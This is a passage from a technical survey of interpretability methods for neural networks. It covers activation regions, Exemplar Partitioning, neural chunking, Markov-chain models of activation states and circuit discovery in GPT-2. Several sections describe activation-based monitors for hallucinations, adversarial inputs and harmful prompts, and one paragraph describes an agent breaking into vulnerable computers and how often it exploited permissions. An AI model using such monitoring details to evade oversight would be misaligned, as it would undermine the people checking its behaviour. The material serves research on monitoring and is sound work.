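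They tested whether the boundaries relate to meaning. In InceptionV1, activations for images of different classes had more boundaries between them per unit of distance than activations for images of the same class. The difference was small but grew towards the output, and it did not appear in an untrained network. If boundaries mark where a direction changes its meaning, scaling up an activation should also change the predicted class mainly where boundaries are dense. This prediction had less support, since many of the changes happened where boundaries were sparse.

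Many language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, such as GELU, which have no sharp switching point. Black and colleagues suggest "soft" polytopes for these, but the network is then only roughly linear inside each region.

### Relaxed decision regions

One way to merge polytopes is to ignore most of the neurons. Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, start from one image and find the training images with the most similar on/off patterns, usually 5 to 10 including the original. Among the neurons that have the same state in all of these images, they keep the 9 to 15 that most often have the opposite state in the rest of the data. The relaxed decision region contains every input that matches the original image on those neurons. Requiring fewer neurons to match gives a larger region and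 a more general concept.

One of their examples shows why exact patterns are impractical. The training image closest to a picture of a stage still differed from it in the states of 2,741 neurons. Even so, the four closest images all showed stages or oboe players, whereas the nearest images by straight-line distance between activations included a spider web and a dishrag.

Chang and colleagues trained three networks to tell cats from dogs, without breed labels. They built regions around 50 random images and measured the share of each region's members that had the same breed as the original image. The averages were 35%, 41% and 35% for the three networks, compared with 30%, 33% and 33% for groups of the nearest images by Hamming distance. The regions capture some information about breed, but most of their members were of a different breed from the original image.

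The method can also suggest why a network made a mistake. When a network classified a French bulldog as a saluki, the researchers compared the image's region with images of correctly labelled bulldogs. The selected neurons responded to long legs, which are typical of salukis. These neurons may have caused the mistake, which an investigator could test by ablating them. Each relaxed region also depends on the image chosen as its starting point, so regions can overlap and do not form a strict partition.

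### Clustering activations

Clustering works on all the activations at once. Black and colleagues used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points and leaves the points between them unassigned. They applied it to activations from GPT2-Small and to on/off patterns, which record only whether each value is above a threshold. They compared the patterns using Hamming distance. Clustering worked even on the patterns, and most of the clusters they inspected had a single meaning. One cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

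Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, used HDBSCAN to cluster the activations of whole layers in image classifiers. Their patterns are clusters of full activations rather than lists of on/off states. Before clustering, they averaged each unit's values over the image so that an object's position would not matter, then divided by the unit's largest absolute value so that units with large values would not dominate. They rejected k-means because it requires the number of clusters in advance, and nobody knows how many concepts a layer has learned.

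One cluster in the classifier ResNet50 V2 consisted of images of people holding fish. Nearly all the training images of tench, a freshwater fish, show someone holding the fish, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the scene more than the fish. Ideally, each cluster would contain every input with a given concept and nothing else. Bäuerle and colleagues consider this unattainable because real images combine many concepts and no clustering algorithm is perfect. A concept missing from the clustered images cannot form a cluster, even if the network has learned it, and more images generally produce more and narrower clusters.

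Researchers at Nokia and the University of Eastern Finland later reran the method on a ResNet-50 classifier with the recommended settings, which left 73–95% of the images unclustered (Tuononen, Vu and colleagues, *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, 2025). Other settings assigned more images to clusters.

Tuononen and colleagues then studied a neural network that decodes radio signals. With clustering settings that left few signals unassigned, nearly all the signals fell into one large cluster. A two-dimensional map of the activations showed a continuous curve, ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. They find this plausible because conventional receivers also adjust gradually to noise. An analyst could still divide the curve into "low noise" and "high noise" regions, but the position of the boundary would be the analyst's choice.

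### How Exemplar Partitioning works

Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning (EP) covers the observed activations with regions of a chosen width, whether or not there are gaps between groups. Each region is built around a stored activation called an exemplar.

The first step is centring. Activations in the residual stream share a large common offset, which makes them all point in roughly the same direction. EP estimates this offset, μ, from a sample of activations. It averages their directions and scales the result to the activations' average length along that direction. It then subtracts μ from each activation a and rescales the result to length 1:

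φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖

EP compares the results by cosine distance, which is one minus cosine similarity. It ranges from 0 for identical directions to 2 for opposite ones.

The second step sets the threshold. In each batch of the sample, EP measures the distances between pairs of activations and finds the p-th percentile. The threshold is the average of these percentiles. At p = 1, for example, about 1% of pairs are closer together than the threshold. The experimenter chooses p, and a smaller value gives a finer partition.

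EP then reads through the text once. If an activation is within the threshold of its nearest exemplar, it joins that exemplar's region. If not, it becomes the exemplar of a new region. Construction stops at the first batch (16,384 activations in Rumbelow's main dictionaries) that creates no new regions. She did not tune this stopping rule, and later text could still create new regions.

EP's exemplars never move, whereas many clustering methods represent a group by its running average, which may be unlike any activation the model produces. The average also shifts as the group grows, and Rumbelow found that this often created huge regions that absorbed most of the data. EP stores each region's average as a summary but assigns activations using only the exemplars.

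The finished dictionary supports three readouts:

- The native readout gives only the nearest region.
- The top-n readout gives the n nearest regions.
- The dense readout gives the distance to every exemplar.

The native readout doesn't use the threshold, so it assigns a region to even a very unusual activation. Only the activation's distance from the exemplar then shows that it is unusual, and a monitor could use that distance to raise an alarm.

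### What a single region leaves out

Suppose the exemplars are f1, f2 and f3 from the small example, and the offset is zero. The table includes the two earlier activations and a slightly uneven mixture.

| Activation | Distance to f1 | Distance to f2 | Distance to f3 | Nearest exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·f2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | f2 |
| f1 + f2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | f1 or f2 (tie) |
| 1.2·f1 + f2 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 1.99 | f1 |

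The native readout for the uneven mixture is f1, the same as for f1 alone. If a failure happens only when f1 and f2 occur together, an investigator could not use the readout to distinguish the failing run from a harmless one. For the even mixture, a tiny change in the strength of f1 or f2 determines the label. Rescaling also removes the difference between f2 and 2·f2.

Reading the two nearest regions gives the right answer for both mixtures. For 2·f2, however, it gives f2 and an absent feature, either f1 or f3. The dense readout distinguishes all three activations but does not give the features' strengths.

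If the threshold is below 0.5, f1 + f2 can become a fourth exemplar, but its region still represents the combination, not f2 alone.

Rumbelow observed this in Gemma-2-2B, using short prompts such as "40 (blue) red" that combined two of three colours. With three regions, the partition sorted the prompts perfectly by their final colour, and with seven it sorted them almost perfectly by the ordered pair of colours. No setting produced a region for "blue in brackets". With 29 regions, the match with colour pairs was much worse because the partition split prompts with the same pair across different regions.

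A coarse partition generally groups activations by their strongest feature, and a finer one splits those groups by weaker features. A feature that is always weaker than its neighbours gets separate regions only after the partition has separated all the stronger features, and by then the dictionary may be too large to read.

To measure how much information is lost by dividing activations into regions, Rumbelow trained classifiers to predict properties of a text, such as its topic or language, from the share of its tokens in each region. With 203 regions, the classifiers were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 95.9% for classifiers that used the activations themselves. With 20,295 regions, accuracy rose to about 87%.

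### Dictionary size and overlap with SAE latents

The experimenter chooses the threshold, and the data determine the number of regions. Rumbelow compared EP dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with a Gemma Scope SAE of about 16,000 latents. For each region's average direction and each latent, she listed up to 100 of the highest-scoring tokens. She counted a match as strong if the overlap score was above 0.5, which for two full lists means more than 50 shared tokens.

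| Percentile p | Regions | Activations used | Regions with a strong SAE match | SAE latents with a strong region match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 203 | 344,064 | 19.7% | 0.28% |
| 8 | 325 | 475,136 | 13.2% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 1,193 | 1,015,808 | 13.4% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 5,129 | 5,029,888 | 11.5% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 20,295 | 15,089,664 | 10.9% | 6.7% |

Lowering p from 10 to 1 multiplies the number of regions by a hundred. The same percentile can give a very different number elsewhere. At p = 1, layer 20 of the instruction-tuned model has only 5,796 regions. The number also depends on the kind of text. With one threshold per layer, code filled 42 to 44 regions at each of three layers, while chat filled 58 at layer 4 and 89 at layer 20.

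The figures in the last column are low partly because 203 regions can't match many of the SAE's latents. But at p = 1 there are more regions than latents, and only 6.7% of latents have a strong match. The two methods therefore mostly produce different units from the same layer. The test compares only the highest-scoring tokens and ignores which tokens belong to each region, so it doesn't prove that either method misses concepts the other finds.

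EP dictionaries also need much less data than SAEs. The one with 5,796 regions used 3.6 million activations, about 1,100 times fewer than a comparable Gemma Scope SAE. The dictionary also slightly outperformed SAE latents at detecting named concepts on the AxBench benchmark.

### Stability across stream orders

The first activation in an empty part of the space becomes the exemplar, so shuffling the text changes the regions. Rumbelow built dictionaries from five different orderings of the text at each of three thresholds. She paired regions across dictionaries so that their average directions were as similar as possible, and looked for a way to predict from one dictionary which regions would reappear in the others.

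Her stability score uses a region's number of members, n, and its coherence, c. Coherence is the length of the members' average after centring and rescaling, so it is 1 if they all point the same way and lower if they spread out:

D = log₁₀(n·c²)

A region with 100 members and a coherence of 0.8 scores 1.81, while one with 5 members and a coherence of 0.95 scores 0.65, because a few activations are weak evidence even when their coherence is high.

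The Spearman correlation between this score and actual stability was about 0.68 at all three thresholds. This measure compares two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The highest-scoring fifth of regions had an average cosine similarity of 0.80–0.83 with their partners, compared with 0.59–0.62 for the lowest-scoring fifth.

Most of the score's predictive power comes from region size. Ranking regions by their number of members alone gave correlations of 0.62–0.65. The score also ranks regions without estimating the probability that each will reappear. It is still useful because an investigator can discard doubtful regions without building a second dictionary, whereas checking whether an SAE's latents reappear usually requires training another SAE.

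### Neural chunking

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, define regions that restrict only some of an activation's coordinates. They call such a region a chunk, after the psychological term for a familiar pattern that people perceive as a whole. A chunk consists of a set of coordinates C, their average values m, and a tolerance Δ. An activation h with d coordinates belongs to the chunk if:

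‖h_C − m‖² / d ≤ Δ

Here h_C is the part of the activation that lies in C. The researchers find chunks in three ways, depending on the size of the network and whether they have labels.

Population averaging requires labels. To find a chunk for "cheese", it averages the activations at every occurrence of the word and keeps the coordinates that stay close to their average each time. Suppose three occurrences give (2.0, 0.1, −1.0), (2.1, 3.0, −1.1) and (1.9, −2.0, −0.9). The first and third coordinates barely change, so C contains those two, with averages of 2.0 and −1.0. Δ is the largest deviation among the examples, 0.02/3, or about 0.007. A new activation of (2.05, 5.0, −1.05) has a deviation of about 0.002, which is below Δ, so it belongs to the chunk even though its second coordinate is unlike any of the examples.

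Discrete sequence chunking, which is for small networks, replaces each neuron's value with the number of the nearest cluster, turning an activation into a string of digits. It then merges strings that often follow one another. Unsupervised chunk discovery is for large networks without labels. It learns a fixed number of directions by maximising the cosine similarity between each activation and its closest direction. Wu and colleagues learned 2,000 directions for each layer of Llama-3-8B from the text of Jane Austen's *Emma*. Like EP, this method can assign every activation to one unit, but the experimenter sets the number of units, and the units don't have to be real activations.

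An activation can belong to several of the chunks found by population averaging, or to none, so a mixture isn't forced into one region. In Llama-3-8B, chunks for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" detected their words with few false alarms at every layer. They did better than individual latents from a public SAE, although the comparison favours chunks because they combine many coordinates selected using labelled examples.

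The researchers also intervened on the chunks. Setting the coordinates in C to their average values for "cheese" steered the model's text towards cheese, and setting them to zero could make the model avoid the word. These examples suggest that the model uses the information in the chunk.

One weakness of population averaging is that it selects individual coordinates, even though the residual stream has no privileged basis. Two models with identical behaviour could therefore have different sets C for the same word. Rotating the coordinates would not change EP's distances, however.

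### One concept in many regions

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging works less well when a network represents a concept differently in different contexts. EP faces a similar objection. One region might contain happy passages about sunshine, and another might contain happy passages about food. Each would help separate happiness from sadness, but nothing in the dictionary would link the two, so an investigator who checked only the first region would miss the happy passages in the second.

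On/off patterns have an advantage here because their labels show which regions share an active neuron. In the small example, the f2 neuron is on in three of the six wedges, and all three have a 1 in the second position. EP regions have no such shared label. SAEs can also scatter a concept across several latents through feature absorption, but they at least allow a general latent to be active alongside a specific one.

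The method's author has replied that the model may have learned two representations of happiness. If so, a method that merged them would produce tidier results but misdescribe the model. In a possible small-scale example, Wu and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time, on sequences containing the words CDAB, AB and ABCD separated by Es. The letters CD are followed by AB in CDAB but by E at the end of ABCD. The trained network's activity contained more varied chunks than an untrained network's, which the researchers interpret as extra states for telling such contexts apart.

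Rumbelow's colour experiment suggests that the partition itself can also cause scattering. With three regions, the second-nearest region always matched the colour in brackets. A bracketed "blue" therefore moved activations towards the same region whether the final colour was red or yellow. This suggests that the finer partition split a shared component between regions.

The list of regions doesn't show which explanation applies to happiness. To test this, one could train a probe to separate happy from sad passages using only examples about sunshine, then try it on passages about food. If the probe works there too, that would suggest the two regions share a representation of happiness. Steering along the probe's direction in both regions could then show whether the model uses that representation.

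## Modelling a run as a sequence of states

Dividing activation space into regions turns a text into a sequence of labels, one for each token. If the activations for five tokens fall in regions A, A, B, B and C, an analyst can write the run as AABBC and count how often B follows A. Each region is then an abstract state, a node in a model of how activations change from token to token.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

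The idea of modelling a run as a sequence of states is older than language models. As a recurrent network reads, it carries forward a single vector containing everything it retains about earlier symbols. If these vectors fall into a few groups, the network behaves like a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. In *Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trace their approach to two studies that extracted such machines from recurrent networks, by Giles and colleagues (1989) and by Omlin and Giles (1996).

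A transformer has no single vector of this kind, because its attention heads can attend to every earlier token. To work around this, *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first approximates the transformer with an automaton whose states are continuous vectors, then uses the L* algorithm to derive a finite automaton from it. The paper tests whether the finite automaton and the transformer classify strings from a formal language in the same way. Agreement shows that the two behave alike, but not that the transformer's activations fall into the automaton's states.

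An automaton also needs a rule for every combination of state and input symbol, which is impractical with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Researchers who study language models therefore usually ignore which token caused a transition and count only how often one state follows another.

### Building the chain

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents a general version of this method for language models. Its first step is to record the activations for each token. Llama-7b has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers per token if all layers are included.

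The second step is principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each activation by its position along the K directions of greatest variance. These directions may not be the most meaningful ones, because massive activations can dominate them.

The third step divides the reduced space into states. A grid cuts each of the K components into M equal intervals, which makes M^K cells. Three components with 5 intervals each give 125 cells, and 10 components with 10 intervals each give ten billion. A Gaussian mixture model instead fits a chosen number of bell-shaped distributions to the data and assigns each activation to the distribution most likely to have produced it. Song and colleagues used 200 to 600 states with Gaussian mixture models and with k-means.

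The last step counts transitions:

T(i, j) = number of moves from i to j / number of all moves from i

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose that normal runs contain 100 moves from each of three states:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

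Runs usually stay in the same state or move from A to B, B to C, or C to A. Given its first state, the sequence AABBC has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.0324. The sequence BACBA has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, so it is 324 times less likely. Longer sequences have lower probabilities because they contain more transitions, so Song and colleagues average the transition probabilities instead of multiplying them. The average is 0.45 for AABBC and 0.1 for BACBA.

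Both sequences contain two As, two Bs and one C, and all three states are equally common in normal runs. The second run is unusual only in the order of its states, so an alarm that checked each activation separately would treat the two runs alike.

A hidden Markov model adds a set of hidden states behind the observed ones. The labels A, B and C become evidence about the hidden state, and each hidden state has its own probabilities of producing each label and of leading to each of the other hidden states. The same label can therefore mean different things in different parts of a run. The Baum-Welch algorithm fits these probabilities from the observed sequences alone, by making those sequences as likely as possible.

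### Binding semantics to states

The states in a chain are identified only by number. Song and colleagues give them scores for a property of interest, such as truthfulness, and call these scores semantics. To detect hallucinations, meaning false or faulty output, they give each state the average truthfulness of the answers that pass through it. To detect adversarial inputs and unusual writing styles, they use the transition probabilities as scores.

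In one example from Song and colleagues, a model answers a question by claiming that water vapor is denser than air. The state for the word "denser" has a truthfulness score of 0.01, and they conclude that the model became abnormal at that word. Such scores look useful for locating faults, but the truthfulness labels apply to whole answers, so a low score means only that the state is common in false answers. We can't tell from the score what the state represents or whether the state caused the error.

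Some ways of dividing activations produce states that are only weakly related to the behaviour being studied. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) applied k-means to activations after PCA and found no obvious pattern linking clusters to hallucinations, though two clusters had slightly higher rates.

Zhu and colleagues' method, PoLLMgraph, instead uses the labels to fit one set of transition probabilities to factual answers and another to hallucinated ones. It then compares the probability of a new sequence under each set. Suppose BACBA has a probability of 0.0001 under the factual set and 0.001 under the hallucinated set. If both kinds of answer are equally common, the new answer is ten times as likely to be hallucinated as factual.

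### LUNA and PoLLMgraph

Song and colleagues tested three language models on seven datasets with 180 combinations of settings. Depending on the task and model, only 20–64% of the settings produced chains whose transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal inputs. The table gives AUROCs for some of the tasks, using only those settings.

| Task | Model | Mean AUROC | Best AUROC |
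|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual writing style | Alpaca-7b | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Unusual writing style | Llama2-7b | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial input | Alpaca-7b | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial input | Llama2-7b | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Alpaca-7b | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Code that fails its tests (HumanEval) | CodeLlama-13b | 0.69 | 0.90 |

The best figures show what the method can do with the right settings, but those settings were chosen after seeing the results. An engineer who had to choose settings in advance should expect results closer to the means, or worse.

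PoLLMgraph was more successful at detecting hallucinations. The table shows its results on TruthfulQA answers from Alpaca-13B, first with labelled examples from the same dataset and then with those from HaluEval, another collection of questions and answers. The first row shows results for an earlier detector that classifies the model's internal activations without modelling transitions.

| Method | AUROC, examples from TruthfulQA | AUROC, examples from HaluEval |
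|---|---|---|
| Internal State classifier | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Markov chain, grid | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Markov chain, Gaussian mixture | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Hidden Markov model, grid | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Hidden Markov model, Gaussian mixture | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The two studies got different results with hidden Markov models. In LUNA, simple Markov chains took the top five places in every task. Simple chains performed similarly in both studies, with a best AUROC of 0.71 for Alpaca-7b in LUNA and 0.73 for Alpaca-13B in PoLLMgraph, so the difference comes from how each study used the hidden states. Song and colleagues suspect that a second layer of states loses information. Zhu and colleagues label the hidden states with the hallucination data, which may be why their hidden Markov models did better.

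The best-performing version of Zhu and colleagues' method makes little use of the order of the states, although they credit their results to it. When predicting whether an answer is a hallucination, the method assumes that each hidden state depends on the answer's label and not on the previous hidden state, so rearranging the sequence would leave the prediction unchanged. Order matters only earlier, when the method learns the hidden states. LUNA's hallucination score also ignores order because it averages the scores of the states. If A, B and C have truthfulness scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, both AABBC and BACBA score 0.72. These results are therefore better evidence that the states are informative than that the transitions between them are.

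### Coverage, succinctness and sensitivity

Song and colleagues also measured the quality of each chain directly. Three of their basic measures need no labels:

- Coverage tests how many states and transitions in new data were absent from the data used to build the chain.
- Succinctness tests how much the chain reduces the number of distinct states and transitions.
- Sensitivity tests how often a small change to an activation changes its state.

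None of these measures is enough to identify a good division. A single region containing every activation would cover all new data, be as succinct as possible, and never change its label, but it would be useless.

The measures can also conflict. Keeping more principal components improved coverage in eight of ten tasks but made the states more sensitive to small changes. K-means and Gaussian mixtures generally had better coverage and succinctness than grids, which create cells even where there are no activations.

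Preciseness was the measure most closely related to detection performance, and its correlation with AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 1.00. It compares each state's average score with the scores of the individual activations in that state, so unlike the three basic measures, it depends on the scores attached to the states. For hallucinations, those scores come from labelled answers, so someone who has no examples of the failure cannot use preciseness.

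### Fewer states, and states of agents

*ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2025) reduces the number of states by modelling only one property, safety. It takes middle-layer activations from safe and harmful prompts and conversations, and uses PCA to reduce them to eight directions. It then groups the results into 32 states with k-means and counts the transitions between states in the safe examples only. An input's score combines the share of safe examples in each of its last few states with the probabilities of the transitions between those states.

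One harmful prompt asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. In the model Vicuna, the prompt's final activations began in a state where 92% of the examples were safe and moved to one where 12% were safe. That move had a probability of 0.01 in safe text. The prompt's total score was 4.8, below the threshold of 5.34, so ReGA classified it as unsafe.

Across six models, the average AUROC for prompts was 0.975 with state and transition scores combined, 0.920 with state scores alone, and 0.865 with transition scores alone. Transitions added information, though the state scores alone achieved most of the combined performance. Wei and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities without harmful examples, so the transition score is also a simple way to monitor for departures from normal behaviour.

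The safe and harmful prompts in this test came from two different datasets, which also supplied the training examples, so differences in style may have made the prompts easier to separate. The method detected 81% of harmful prompts from HarmBench, a separate dataset, on average, but only 43% for the model Koala. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to interpret the states directly.

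Other researchers have applied the same approach to human-readable material. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) clusters the steps in a model's written reasoning, with a summary of each cluster written by hand. *ProbGuard* (2025) monitors AI agents, which are language models that take actions through software tools. It represents each state as a list of true-or-false statements about the agent's situation, chosen for their relevance to safety.

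*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that tries to break into deliberately vulnerable computers. A language model sorts the agent's commands and their results into categories, and an algorithm called Alergia turns the sequences of categories into a Markov chain. In a chain built from 20 runs on one computer, after the agent found a permission it could exploit, it exploited it immediately in 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. These states are much easier to name than clusters of activations, but they describe what the agent did, not what happened inside the network.

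### Clusters and true states

To test whether clusters match a network's real states, researchers need a task where those states are known. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow a set of objects through rearrangements and report the order after each one. The correct order is known at every token, and it is one of six possible orders for three objects or 120 for five.

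Some of the models Li and colleagues studied combined rearrangements in groups that doubled in length at each layer. At the eighth token, the activation after one layer represents the combined effect of the last two rearrangements, and after two layers it represents the last four. It first contains the current order after three layers, when it represents all eight. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any of the models used the obvious method of updating the order one step at a time.

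Two kinds of experiment supported this doubling pattern. Probes for the current order were accurate on exponentially longer sequences in deeper layers. Li and colleagues also replaced activations in an altered run with those from the original run to see which ones restored the original answer. They caution that the real mechanism is probably more complex.

Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then found the rest of the answer by a similar doubling process. The order of the training data alone sometimes determined which method a model learned.

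Li and colleagues' findings suggest what clustering the activations would produce, although they did not try it. In an early layer, a cluster might contain runs with the same recent rearrangements but different current orders. In a model that uses the odd-even shortcut, clustering might find two groups, each containing half of the possible orders. Near the final layer of some three-object models, the six orders form the corners of a triangular prism, so six clusters could match the true states well. How well clusters match the true states therefore depends on the layer and the training run, even when the task is the same.

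Sometimes there may be no discrete states to find. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six language models sequences of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Someone who sees only the letters can't be certain of the generator's hidden state, but can calculate the probability of each state. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the language models' activations, with R² values of 0.83–0.99 at the best layers (1 is a perfect fit). Replacing the encoded probabilities with unrelated ones substantially worsened the models' predictions, which suggests that the models use the probabilities they encode.

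Dividing activations into regions splits this continuous range into pieces. With two hidden states and a boundary at 50%, an activation representing 51% confidence in the first state would fall in the same region as one representing 99%. However, Balcells and colleagues used only two or three different letters in each sequence, so ordinary text may produce different patterns.

### Too many cells and too little history

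A fine grid quickly produces more cells than the data can fill. LUNA's best adversarial result for Alpaca-7b came from a setting with ten principal components and more than ten billion cells. Even a million activations could occupy at most one in 10,000 of them. Many transitions in new text would then have no earlier examples, and the chain would assign them zero probability whether they were dangerous or merely new. Such a chain may still detect novelty, but nobody could name its states.

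Using fewer cells does not remove a transformer's dependence on earlier tokens. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) models text generation as a Markov chain whose state includes the internal representations of every token so far. That state contains all the information needed to continue the text, but it grows with each token. A chain of regions keeps only a rough label for the latest activation, and a transformer can use earlier information that the label omits.

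For example, suppose that normal runs contain only the sequences ABC and CBA, in equal numbers. Half of the moves from B go to C and half go to A. Once a run has reached AB, a Markov chain therefore assigns equal probability to C and A, although ABA never occurs in normal runs. A monitor based on the chain would not flag ABA as a fault.

One remedy is to include recent history in each state. Song and colleagues tried windows of up to three steps with their grids. But 400 states make 160,000 possible pairs, so longer histories soon produce too many cells again. Alergia adds history more selectively. It starts with a tree of all observed sequences and merges branches only if they lead to similar futures. With enough data, it would keep "B after A" separate from "B after C" in the example.

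An analyst can also test the assumption before relying on the chain. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits Markov chains to records of agents' actions, tests how many earlier states the chain needs, and checks how well it fits the data. In the example, knowing one more earlier state raises the probability of the correct continuation from 0.5 to 1, so such a test would reject the simple chain.

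## Grouping components into circuits and subspaces

A chain of states records which activations tend to follow one another, and a list of latents records what is active at one token. Neither shows how the network produced its output. Suppose two small networks each have units A and B, both equal to 1, and an output of 2. In the first, A activates B, and the output is twice B. In the second, the input activates A and B separately, and the output is their sum. The lists of active units are identical, but setting A to zero reduces the output to 0 in the first network and to 1 in the second. Someone repairing a faulty output needs to know how the units are connected as well as which ones are active.

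*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads or neurons, and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a part of that graph, so it includes the connections between components as well as the components themselves.

### Patching one connection at a time

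*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that several earlier studies had followed. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a way to measure it. For example, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The measure is the probability of numbers above 17 minus the probability of other numbers. The researchers also need contrasting prompts that don't produce the behaviour, such as sentences where the first year ends in 01, so almost any number could follow.

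Next, researchers choose how detailed the graph should be. The nodes might be whole attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, or a separate copy of each component for every token position.

The experiments themselves use activation patching. The researchers run the contrasting prompt and store its activations, then run the original prompt with one stored activation in place of the normal one. If the measure drops sharply, the replaced activation carried information that the behaviour needs. Patching a whole component affects everything that reads from it. Path patching is more precise because it replaces only what component i sends to component j:

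effect of i→j = measure in the normal run − measure with the i→j activation replaced

Conmy and colleagues prefer stored activations to zeros or averages, which may be values that the network never produces.

Their algorithm, ACDC, automates these experiments. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output, replacing each connection's value with the one from the contrasting prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. For the task with years, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, and human researchers had already identified all 68.

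The circuit ACDC finds can depend on which replacement activations it uses and the order in which it tests connections. In two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from contrasting prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. If either of two connections is enough for the behaviour, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other. The order of testing changed the results in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments. ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the behaviour.

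Testing each connection requires another run of the model, which is slow for large graphs. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced a faster method that estimates the effects of all connections from gradients.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The best-known worked example uses prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues measured this behaviour in GPT-2 small by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences. The contrasting prompts used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and none was the obvious answer.

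GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. The researchers first patched the direct connection from each head to the output and found three heads for which this sharply reduced the logit difference. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend mostly to "Mary". To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

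They then looked for the heads that direct this attention to "Mary" and found four. Patching all four made the copying heads attend more to "John". Another step back led to heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous Token | Copies information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | At the second "John", attends to the first and signals the repetition |
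| Induction | Sends a similar signal, using the output of the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | Turns the Name Movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name Mover | Attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Negative Name Mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover | Takes over the copying if the Name Movers are removed |

Unlike a list of active units, this account shows, for example, that the S-Inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and that the position has the larger effect on the Name Movers.

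Removing all the Name Movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly took over. Someone debugging the model with ablation alone could have concluded that the Name Movers hardly mattered.

Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact and did not explain what they contribute. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little damage, but the model could not do the task with all of them removed.

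### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit found this way could omit important components or include useless ones, so Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. F(M) is the whole model's average logit difference. F(C) is the same average when only circuit C operates normally and every other head's activation is replaced with its average over the contrasting prompts. C∖K is circuit C without the set of components K, and v is a single component.

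| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(M) and F(C) are close | They differ by 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance |
| Completeness | F(M∖K) and F(C∖K) are close for every K in the circuit | The largest difference found was 3.09 |
| Minimality | For every v, there is some K such that removing v from C∖K changes F substantially | Every component changed F by at least 1% of F(M) |

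A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose a model has two identical branches, and either one produces the full score of 4. A circuit containing only the first branch is perfectly faithful, but removing that branch from both the circuit and the model lowers the circuit's score to 0 and leaves the model's at 4. A circuit with both branches is complete. Removing one component from it doesn't change the score, because the other branch still works, so a tester checking minimality can remove the second branch before testing a component in the first.

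Nobody can check every possible K, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small differences. The difference of 3.09 came from a search that chose heads one at a time to maximize the difference. It equals 87% of the model's normal score, so the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. Readers can therefore infer little from a published faithfulness score about how a model will respond to ablations.

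### Sparse feature circuits

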